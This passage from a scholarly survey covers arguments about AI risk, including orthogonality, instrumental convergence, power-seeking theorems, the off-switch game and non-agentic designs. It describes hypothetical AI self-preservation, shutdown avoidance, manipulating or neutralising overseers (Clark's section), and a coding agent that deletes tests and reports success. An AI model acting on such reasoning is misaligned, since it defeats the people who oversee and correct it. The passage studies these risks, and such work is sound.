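| To be rational | It turns a vague goal into a definite score, so that it can compare a quick win with a surer one |
| To preserve its goal | It stops anyone from turning it into a robot that prefers draws |
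| To prevent counterfeit success | It does not tamper with its own record of wins, which would raise the count without winning a game |
| To protect itself | It avoids damage and shutdown |
| To acquire resources and use them efficiently | It obtains more computers and electricity and wastes neither |

The fourth drive depends on the machine's goal. A robot whose goal is to win games gains nothing by faking its record, but the goal of Legg and Hutter's ideal agent is to maximize the reward signal itself, so it would fake that signal if it could.

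Russell and Norvig make a similar point in the fourth edition of their textbook about a chess machine that blackmails its opponent or takes over extra computers. This behaviour follows logically from making victory the machine's only objective, so they don't consider it insane.

### Two theses about goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the worry into two claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. In his best-known example, a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might turn the whole Earth, including its people, into paperclips.

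Game-playing programs make the thesis plausible. A chess program that searches for the moves most likely to win can, with a change of sign, search equally hard for the moves most likely to lose. AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, pursues whatever its environment rewards, so its intelligence is independent of its goal. The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for exceptions, such as an agent whose final goal is to become stupid.

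*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) rejects the separation of goals from intelligence. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This is a good reason to doubt that goals and abilities are combined at random, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, whose thesis is about which combinations are possible. It is also only limited reassurance, since a crocodile's intelligence serves its values too, and those don't include human welfare.

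The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's final goal unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. A paperclip maximiser would resist any attempt to make it dislike paperclips, because that would lead to fewer paperclips.

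### The argument step by step

Together, these ideas give the following argument:

1. Intelligence is skill at achieving goals.
2. Almost any level of this skill can go with almost any final goal.
3. For most final goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps its goal and gains resources.
4. A sufficiently skilful agent would act on this, and people might be unable to stop it.
5. People may build such an agent with a goal that leaves out things they care about.
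6. The agent could then do enormous harm, even if it made no mistakes in pursuing its goal.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 depend on the definition of intelligence. If intelligence includes good judgement about which goals are worth having, step 2 is false, because a brilliant paperclip maximiser would not count as intelligent. But one could replace "intelligence" with "skill at achieving goals" in the argument, and the machine would be just as dangerous. The broader definition answers the argument only if nothing can have that skill without good judgement about goals.

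Steps 3 and 5 don't depend on the definition, because step 3 is about which means serve which ends and step 5 is about human designers. Russell illustrates step 5 with a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives everyone alive tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

If intelligence means error-free performance, the argument applies to only some intelligent machines. Steps 3 and 4 do not apply to a calculator that always gives the right square root, because it has no goal in the world to protect. But an agent whose specification is "make as many paperclips as possible" could destroy a city and still meet that specification without error, as long as it made as many paperclips as it could.

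### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises, but think each is true of a different kind of intelligence, so no conclusion follows from combining them.

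In the first premise, superintelligence means far exceeding human performance in virtually every domain, which is a form of general intelligence. In the second, intelligence means instrumental rationality, or skill at finding ways to achieve given ends. Müller and Cannon tried using each meaning in both premises and found a problem each time.

They doubt the orthogonality thesis if both premises are about general intelligence. People reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and act on the result. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to see this as a waste of a life. A machine that exceeds people in every domain should be able to do the same.

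Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be dangerous if both premises are about instrumental rationality. Existing superhuman programs for chess and Go threaten nobody because they take only the board into account. To become a threat, a chess program would have to start taking into account its power supply and its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can reconsider the problem as the general does would not also consider whether its goal was worth pursuing.

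Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program of enormous ability. According to those who fear such machines, it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently could not conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go, a limit Müller and Cannon find arbitrary.

Defenders of the argument could add the assumption that no goal is better than any other, so that a machine reflecting on its goals would have nothing to discover. Müller and Cannon reply that anyone who relies on this assumption should state it and argue for it. Defenders could instead assume that the machine would see what is right but feel no motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon think this also needs a defence, and that it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They still think a highly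 capable machine with only instrumental rationality could cause great damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly.

### Reflecting on a final goal

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises need only instrumental rationality. Every aspect of intelligence he could think of would serve some goal. For example, a paperclip maximiser would write excellent moral philosophy if it could get more paperclips that way.

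Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but he expects it to keep the goal in nearly all cases. Suppose the paperclip maximiser considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It needs a criterion for comparing the two goals, and at that moment its goal is still to make paperclips. It therefore chooses the goal that would lead to more paperclips, which is usually the one it already has.

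He allows for unusual exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine agrees, the stronger AI will build and maintain 10^17 paperclips. The machine then rewrites its own goal because doing so produces the most paperclips.

In discussing the Go program's forbidden thoughts, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent program could certainly consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. But intelligence also involves rejecting falsehoods, so a more intelligent agent is less able to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim about killing humans is false for this program, and accepting it would be a mistake.

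The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as an error. If some moral claims are true whatever anyone's goals are, a reasoner that never errs would accept them. Häggström points out that accepting them would not be enough to change its behaviour. It could agree that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments and carry on, because its goal concerns Go. Moral truth would stop it only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could find them, and knowing them compelled the agent to obey them.

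Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that if it holds, much of his own reasoning fails. Even then people might not be safe. If the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a machine that obeyed it might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel more pleasure. He concludes that doubts about the argument lower the probability of a catastrophe without bringing it to zero. His own estimate for the next hundred years was around 10%.

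### Whether the dilemma holds

In reply to critics, Müller and Cannon said they had meant that superintelligent AI would definitely be out of human control, but they accepted that a weaker premise might be enough. They maintained that a machine general enough to threaten humanity would be too general for the orthogonality thesis to apply. When a critic asked why reflection should lead a machine to better goals, they said they assumed that the results would not be random. They acknowledged that they had no theory of goals, including no account of whether some goals must stay fixed for an agent to judge anything.

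The logical charge fails because "intelligence" can have the same meaning in both premises. Legg and Hutter's definition, success at goals in a wide range of environments, already includes the ability to look beyond the chessboard. An agent with this ability can think about anything that affects its goal, including what people will find morally outrageous, without having to change the goal. Müller and Cannon's own example supports this, since the general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war.

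Their objection does expose Häggström's assumption that his paperclip maximiser has a single, fixed goal, which is why it keeps that goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't adopt a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips. That is true by definition, but it leaves open whether real machines will have single, fixed goals. Human goals are often vague and changeable, and the goals of a machine that learns from human writing might be too.

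Changeable goals are not necessarily safer. Intelligent people have reflected at length and devoted themselves to very different goals, some of them murderous. Müller and Cannon's argument requires reflection to lead reliably to goals that are good for people, since goals that are merely "not random" could still be terrible.

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, accepts the orthogonality thesis and reserves "wisdom" for the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. In one of his examples, a coding agent told to clean up a collection of software deletes the tests and reports success. He argues that designers would have to build wisdom in separately, because the agent would not gain it by getting better at carrying out the instruction.

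### Counting the options that a choice keeps open

Instrumental convergence was at first an informal claim. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues made part of it precise with theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their basic idea is that an agent with more options can satisfy more goals.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or go through a doorway into a room with two places, A and B, where it can stay forever. It is patient enough that only its final position matters. The rewards for the three positions are 0, 1 and 2, and there are six ways to assign them:

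| Off | A | B | Best final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Off |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Off |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | B |

Shutting down is best in two cases and entering the room is best in four. If the room had nine places, shutting down would be best in only one case in ten. The agent avoids shutdown in most cases because shutdown is only one of several positions, not because it has any desire to survive.

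Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the total reward the agent can get from s if it acts as well as possible. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a lower γ gives less weight to later rewards. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns what the agent can still bring about, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

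If the six assignments above are equally likely, the power of being off is the average reward there, which is 1. At the doorway, the agent can choose the better of A and B, which is worth 1 in two cases and 2 in four. The power of the doorway is therefore 10/6, or about 1.67.

The first theorem applies when the options from one state include a copy of the options from another, possibly with different labels. For most reward functions, the state with more options then has at least as much power as the other, whatever the value of γ. "Most" here means that, among all the variants of any reward function formed by swapping rewards between states, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other. The second theorem gives a similar result for actions. If two actions lead to separate regions that the agent cannot reach in any other way, and one region contains a copy of the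 other's options, then for most reward functions going to the larger region is at least as likely to be optimal as going to the smaller one.

These results concern ideal agents with every possible arrangement of rewards, not machines that people have built or are likely to build. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the approach to agents that learn some goal consistent with their training, and argued that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result is also mathematical, and it assumes that training gives the agent a goal.

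An earlier model, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015, represents resources directly. Its universe consists of regions of bits. An agent can use up a bit in one region to gain a unit of energy, then use that energy to restore a bit in another. Suppose the agent values each good bit in the human region at 1 and each good bit elsewhere at 3. Each time it uses up a good bit in the human region to restore one elsewhere, it loses 1 and gains 3, so it strips the human region despite caring about it somewhat. If the weights were reversed, it would move resources to the human region instead.

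### From useful power to catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that designers set the weights in the bit model, and that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to think designers would give humanity a low weight. Moving resources from one region to another is also ordinary and often reasonable. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would need to show that an agent is likely to do it on a scale that permanently disempowers humanity.

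Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

1. Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

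Each claim is stronger than the last. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people try to rule the world, and most would not enjoy it. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues mainly support a claim about avoiding shutdown.

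He then objects to their counting argument with an example. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, it contains a copy of all the options in the rest of the environment. By the second theorem, for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is then at least as likely to be optimal as going anywhere else. If agents would behave this way, designers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states doesn't determine what it does, and we can learn little about shutdown by counting them.

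Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of how else those values could be assigned to its options. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If blackmail and murder are also possible, helping her is best in only a quarter of the ways to rearrange his four values, but this doesn't make him 75% likely to commit a crime. A count of possible goals predicts an agent's behaviour only if the process that produced the agent could easily have given it the other goals.

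This objection is persuasive. The theorems show that a goal which favours shutdown is unusual among all possible goals, but designers do not pick goals at random from that collection. The theorems don't address whether training comes close enough to the goals designers want. Thorstad also complains that the feared machines are supposed to be clever enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to respond to the reasons against doing so.

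Thorstad's evidence about moral understanding is less convincing. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused on moral grounds. This suggests a modern system would not misread the request as crudely as Russell's imaginary one. But a machine can correctly identify what people would want without having that as its goal, as Häggström's Go program does, and an answer to a question is only weak evidence of what a system would do with real power.

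### Predicting an agent with unknown goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence using fewer assumptions about the agent's goals than Turner and colleagues made. His agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a gamble over those outcomes. In the simplest case, the agent has more power in one position than in another if it can choose all the same gambles and at least one more.

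Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the position with more power in this sense. If the extra gambles extend the range of choice in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that position, and it will risk a bad outcome to get there if the risk is small enough. Survival usually fits this description, since an agent that is still running can normally produce the same result as its own destruction by doing nothing. Free information fits at least the weaker description, because the agent can always ignore it.

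In practice, most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. For example, if there are four possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

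| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes nearly every outcome still wants power so that it can avoid the worst ones. If it likes almost none, it wants power to bring about the best. Nobody can predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

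The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power. Being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is attractive whatever the agent wants, unless it already expects to do very well without that power or would have to give up too much to get it. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of a machine with a good chance of dominating the world than that of one among many rivals of similar strength. The argument for danger is strongest where step 4, about the loss of human control, is already likely.

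A person or machine can have power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering pizza, and each would go along with any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. But when people and machines want different things and will not defer to one another, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot prevent it.

### Human control as a risk to a settled goal

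An agent whose goal requires continued work has a reason to avoid shutdown, and this argument does not depend on counting possible goals. Clark (2026) builds on this point in *The Veto Variable*. If people can cancel a machine's goal at any time, and cancelling it would leave it less fully achieved, then the machine can expect to achieve more if people become less likely to use their veto. This applies even to a machine whose goal is human welfare.

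A machine that values welfare has a strong reason not to kill people, but Clark argues that it may still have a reason to manipulate the few who oversee it. Suppose the machine's goal is the total welfare of a billion people, and it could increase that total by 1% by neutralising its overseers. Even if this destroyed all of the overseers' own welfare, the loss would outweigh the gain only if they made up more than 1% of the population, or ten million people, which is far larger than a normal oversight team.

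The calculation assumes that welfare simply adds up, that manipulation harms nobody except the overseers, and that people would never improve anything by intervening. The conclusion depends most on the last assumption. An agent that expects to make mistakes, about its goal or in pursuing it, has reason to keep people who can correct it. Clark accepts that the incentive then disappears or reverses, and that it is unclear how many real systems would have settled goals. The argument therefore applies to machines that are confident they need no correction, whether or not they are right.

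Philosophers have also questioned how general the incentive to survive is. Dmitri Gallow found that agents with random desires tend to preserve those desires, keep later choices open and leave less to chance, but he found no general bias towards survival. Clark replies that his argument doesn't rely on random desires, because a goal that takes time to achieve is enough to create the incentive. His reply supports an incentive to survive but doesn't establish how strong it is, so it doesn't show that a machine would act on it.

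### Coherent preferences and goal-directed behaviour

Most of these arguments assume that an advanced machine will maximise expected value. One reason is that a machine that didn't would violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and might be exploitable, like a trader who pays for a series of swaps and ends up with what he started with. Omohundro thought that self-improving systems would eventually express their goals as utility functions, and Yudkowsky argued that the pressures that shape capable agents would eliminate exploitable agents.

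In 2018 Rohin Shah, later one of Turner's co-authors, objected that satisfying the axioms implies almost nothing about behaviour, because any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function over complete histories. For example, a robot that only twitches does so if its utility function assigns 1 to every history in which it responds to each situation exactly as it in fact does, and 0 to every other history. Yet this robot has no use for money and lets anyone switch it off. The trader's behaviour can also maximise expected utility, since the trader may simply enjoy making the trades.

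Predicting that an agent will seek resources requires assuming that its goal concerns something more limited, such as how many paperclips exist at the end. This assumption about the agent's goal is reasonable for many useful machines, but it does not follow from the axioms.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can also reject an axiom without being exploitable. An agent with incomplete preferences might, for example, be unable to rank a theatre ticket against either a good concert seat or a slightly worse one. A dealer could offer to swap the agent's good concert seat for the theatre ticket, then the theatre ticket for the worse seat. If the agent accepts both trades, it ends up with a seat it likes less than the one it had.

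The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the good concert seat, it refuses the worse one and keeps the theatre ticket. A critic might answer that the agent now behaves as if it preferred the theatre ticket to the worse seat, and that enough such choices could make it look like an ordinary maximiser. But the rule depends on what the agent has given up, and no fixed preference determined its first trade. The example shows that an agent can avoid exploitation without complete preferences.

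Adam Bales likewise concluded that the argument from exploitation fails to show that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility. An agent with inconsistent preferences loses money only if it receives offers that exploit them, and it may receive very few. Tarsney also doubts the argument, though he keeps the standard assumption that instrumental rationality means maximising expected utility. Clark says his argument does not cover agents with incomplete preferences, and Thornley has proposed using such preferences to build machines that do not resist shutdown.

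These objections refute the idea that any sufficiently capable system must come to pursue goals single-mindedly, but someone may still build one that does. Tarsney expects developers to choose to make AI systems increasingly agentic, because a system that carries out complex plans on its own can replace human labour. The danger would then remain, and would depend on what developers build and how well they control its goals.

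## Proposals to give up the fixed goal or the goal itself, from 2016

The argument that goal-achieving machines are dangerous assumes that the machine has a fixed goal and protects it from interference. Some researchers have tried to design machines without such a goal. Stuart Russell proposed machines that serve human preferences without knowing for certain what those preferences are. Others, including Yoshua Bengio, have proposed building very capable systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own.

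In the standard model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its objectives. Russell explained his revision of this model in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: machines are beneficial to the extent that their actions achieve our objectives. The machine starts out uncertain about our objectives and learns about them from what people do. It is still a rational agent, but nobody has written down its performance measure.

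### The car that is safest in the garage

Chess and finding the shortest route on a map come with an objective, but most tasks outside such artificial settings do not. Russell and Norvig give the example of a self-driving car whose objective is safety. Every drive carries some risk from other drivers and from equipment failure, so the car can meet its specification without error only by staying in the garage, where it is useless.

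The designers could add progress towards the destination, but they would then have to decide how much risk a saved minute is worth. Suppose a slow road takes 20 minutes with a one-in-a-million chance of injury, and a fast road takes 15 minutes with twice that chance. The car should take the fast road only if preventing one injury is worth less than five million minutes of travel time, or about nine and a half years. Few designers could defend an exact figure. The designers would also need figures for annoying other drivers and for braking hard enough to shake the passengers. A perfectly rational car would keep acting on any figure they got wrong.

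### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) studies when a robot that is uncertain about human preferences would let a person switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility but doesn't know how much she would gain or lose from a particular action. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or defer, which means telling her its plan and waiting for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

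Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and that she knows which. Its choices have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch alone. Deferring helps because the human's decision gives it information about what she wants. If the robot were uncertain but could learn nothing more, it would value the action at its average of 1 and go ahead. A lightning strike could also shut the robot down, but would be equally likely whether the action was good or bad, so the robot would have reason to protect itself from lightning.

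The general result, for a human who always judges correctly, is that the robot never loses by deferring. If it thinks the action could be good and could be bad, it strictly gains. Writing U for the unknown value of the action, the gain over the robot's next-best choice is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × p(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × p(U < 0) }

In the example, this is 6, the smaller of 7 and 6, and deferring does beat acting by 6. I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem in 1967. An agent that maximises expected value and is sure to update its beliefs correctly never expects to do worse by getting free information before it decides.

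A robot with a fixed, known goal, by contrast, has a reason to disable its off switch unless the human is infallible. If the robot is certain that an action is worth 10 and the human errs with probability e, deferring to her is worth 10(1 − e), which is less than 10 for any e above zero.

### When the human makes mistakes

People do make mistakes, so suppose that the human in the example gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

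0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

Deferring is better than acting until e reaches 6/13, or about 0.46. The robot therefore does better to defer even to a very unreliable human, but not to one who decides by tossing a coin, because deferring is then worth only 0.5.

This tolerance depends on how unsure the robot is. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20, and only the robot's confidence that the action is good changes.

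| Confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot should sometimes ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where offering the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. In their own model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which makes deferring more attractive than it would be with a constant error rate. For instance, a human might wrongly stop the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allow the bad one, where more is at stake, only 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 4.4.

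The philosopher Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that very little error can remove the incentive. A robot assistant thinks that booking a certain hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if the owner's answer always reflects what she wants, but less than 40 if it misleads the robot more than about 1.2% of the time. Her answer might mislead the robot because she mishears the question, lies, or deceives herself about her preferences.

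Neth accepts that a robot with good evidence that the human is wrong can reasonably go ahead if it started with sensible beliefs about human preferences. But Russell's proposal was attractive because designers would no longer have to write down the right objective. If the robot's willingness to defer depends on its initial beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already constructed cases in which a programmer's mistake removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command, and recommended looking for designs that remain safe as long as one small, verified module works.

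Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely unsure of everything. Suppose the action is good 99% of the time, but they program the robot to believe it is good only 70% of the time, and the human errs one time in ten. The robot defers to the human and earns 8.89 on average, when it could have earned 9.7 by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this kind of loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They concluded that a robot is hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

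Neth also questions whether the robot will value information at all. Good's theorem fails for agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, since they may avoid evidence that could mislead them. It also fails for an agent that gives any probability to updating its beliefs incorrectly, and in complex cases exact updating takes more computation than any real machine can do. The guarantee in the off-switch game therefore assumes perfect rationality, and has the same weakness that led Simon and Russell to study bounded rationality.

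### A robot that has finished learning

In the original game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that with other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this the main objection to the approach. People might tell an uncertain AI that it should accept shutdown because they know more than it does about its ideal target. But the AI may do even better by studying people until they no longer know more than it does, and then acting without them. The AI would then have moved from the first row of the table above to the last.

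A supporter of Russell's approach can answer that an AI which has really learned what people want will do it, including stopping when they have good reason to ask. That is true, but people need an off switch most when the learning has gone wrong, and an AI that started with bad assumptions could become just as confident as one that started with good ones. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about which colour people prefer, so it might accept advice about that and still never learn that they don't want the paperclips.

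The off-switch game shows that the right kind of uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction, but it doesn't protect against errors in the machine's account of what it is uncertain about. Clark mentions the AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that developers instead reward deference directly in training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, in the hope that willingness to be corrected becomes a stable trait. The machine would not need to calculate that deferring is worthwhile, but the off-switch theorem doesn't support this approach.

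### When the human knows less than the machine

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, again including Russell, drops this assumption. In its example, a user asks an AI to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI knows only which version its deletion code was written for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

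| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The AI and the user do better if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The AI therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational user in half the cases, even though both have the same interests.

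The user benefits on average, so it would be odd to call this misbehaviour. But designers may have to choose between the best expected result and an AI that always waits for approval. In this example, the conflict disappears if the AI can tell the user which code it has, because the user can then make every decision and the average rises to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies, such as giving the human more information or letting the two exchange short messages, can make the AI defer less often.

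*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions that are together sufficient for an AI of Russell's kind to shut down when it should. Two of them are that the AI knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. A very capable machine might meet the first, but no real person would always meet the second.

### Tools and services

Other proposals remove the agent instead of making it uncertain. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps. Google Maps searches for the best route and shows it to the user, but it doesn't drive the car. The user can ask for another route or ignore the suggestion. Tool AI can be very good at finding ways to reach a goal, which many definitions count as intelligence, without acting to achieve it.

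In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that developers could reach superhuman ability through many AI services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. To build a bridge, for example, people might use one service to propose designs, another to test them under load and a third to estimate costs. Other services would develop new services. Together, the services could eventually do any task that a single superintelligent agent could, but none of them would need a long-term goal for the world.

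These proposals weaken the first step of the argument for danger. If a system can be highly capable without pursuing a goal of its own, developers don't have to work out how to give it the right one. But a system that only gives advice may still have goals. Suppose developers train a route planner on how satisfied its users say they are. This training rewards the planner for its effect on drivers, and it could raise its score either by finding better routes or by describing poor ones in a way that pleases people.

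### The Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed the Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations with theories and answer questions with probabilities, but would not act. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) then gave a formal safety argument for its central part, the Predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace the danger of current systems to goals that nobody specified. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, and later training on human approval rewards it for influencing people.

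The design is meant to prevent the first problem by changing the training data. Most text would enter the data only as a record that somebody said something. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The system would treat the statement as an event to explain and the truth of the claim as a separate unknown. It could then explain why someone wrote a sentence without learning to write such sentences. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would enter as facts.

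The Predictor learns from these data to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its initial beliefs and the evidence by Bayes' rule. AIXI updates its beliefs in the same way but then chooses an action, which the Predictor does not do. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers are calibrated and do not depend on their effects. An honest answer can still be wrong if the evidence is poor. This standard is closer to error-free performance than to rational agency. Its specification is the posterior, although no machine could compute that exactly.

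A separate program, which people can inspect, selects which answers to release. It includes a guardrail that uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a specified harm compared with saying nothing. The guardrail measures the rise in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. With a limit of 0.5, it would withhold an answer that raised the chance from 1% to 2%, a log-odds rise of about 0.7, but release one that raised it from 1% to 1.1%, a rise of about 0.1.

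### The safety argument step by step

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with always staying silent. Their argument that training is unlikely to produce one goes as follows:

1. The target of training has no goal. The Predictor's loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the target, is zero only when they match the posterior, which depends only on initial beliefs and data. The posterior may describe a murderer's plans without sharing them.
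2. Training never rewards or selects a Predictor for what its answers cause after release. It can learn to predict consequences, but gets no credit for bringing them about.
3. The harms in question are hard to cause by accident. To cause one, the Predictor would have to underestimate danger again and again, in a coordinated way that lets a harmful plan continue.
4. Among untrained Predictors with about the same loss, very few make errors that fit together like this. Let R be the largest such fraction at any level of loss.
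5. Training could still make dangerous Predictors more common among those with the same loss, because of some accidental link to the features it does respond to. Let C be the largest factor by which it does so.
6. At every stage of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is therefore at most C × R.

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at any level of loss, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the limit would be 1, which is no reassurance. The last step is simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are in fact small.

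Bengio and colleagues illustrate how small R might be with a hypothetical Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

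The estimate of R depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. A single false idea, such as that flattery is always harmless, could cause a Predictor to make all 10,000 mistakes. If the mistakes always occurred together, R would be one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues recognise that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors follow patterns that are common among Predictors. They also acknowledge that R and C cannot be computed directly in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

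### Further assumptions

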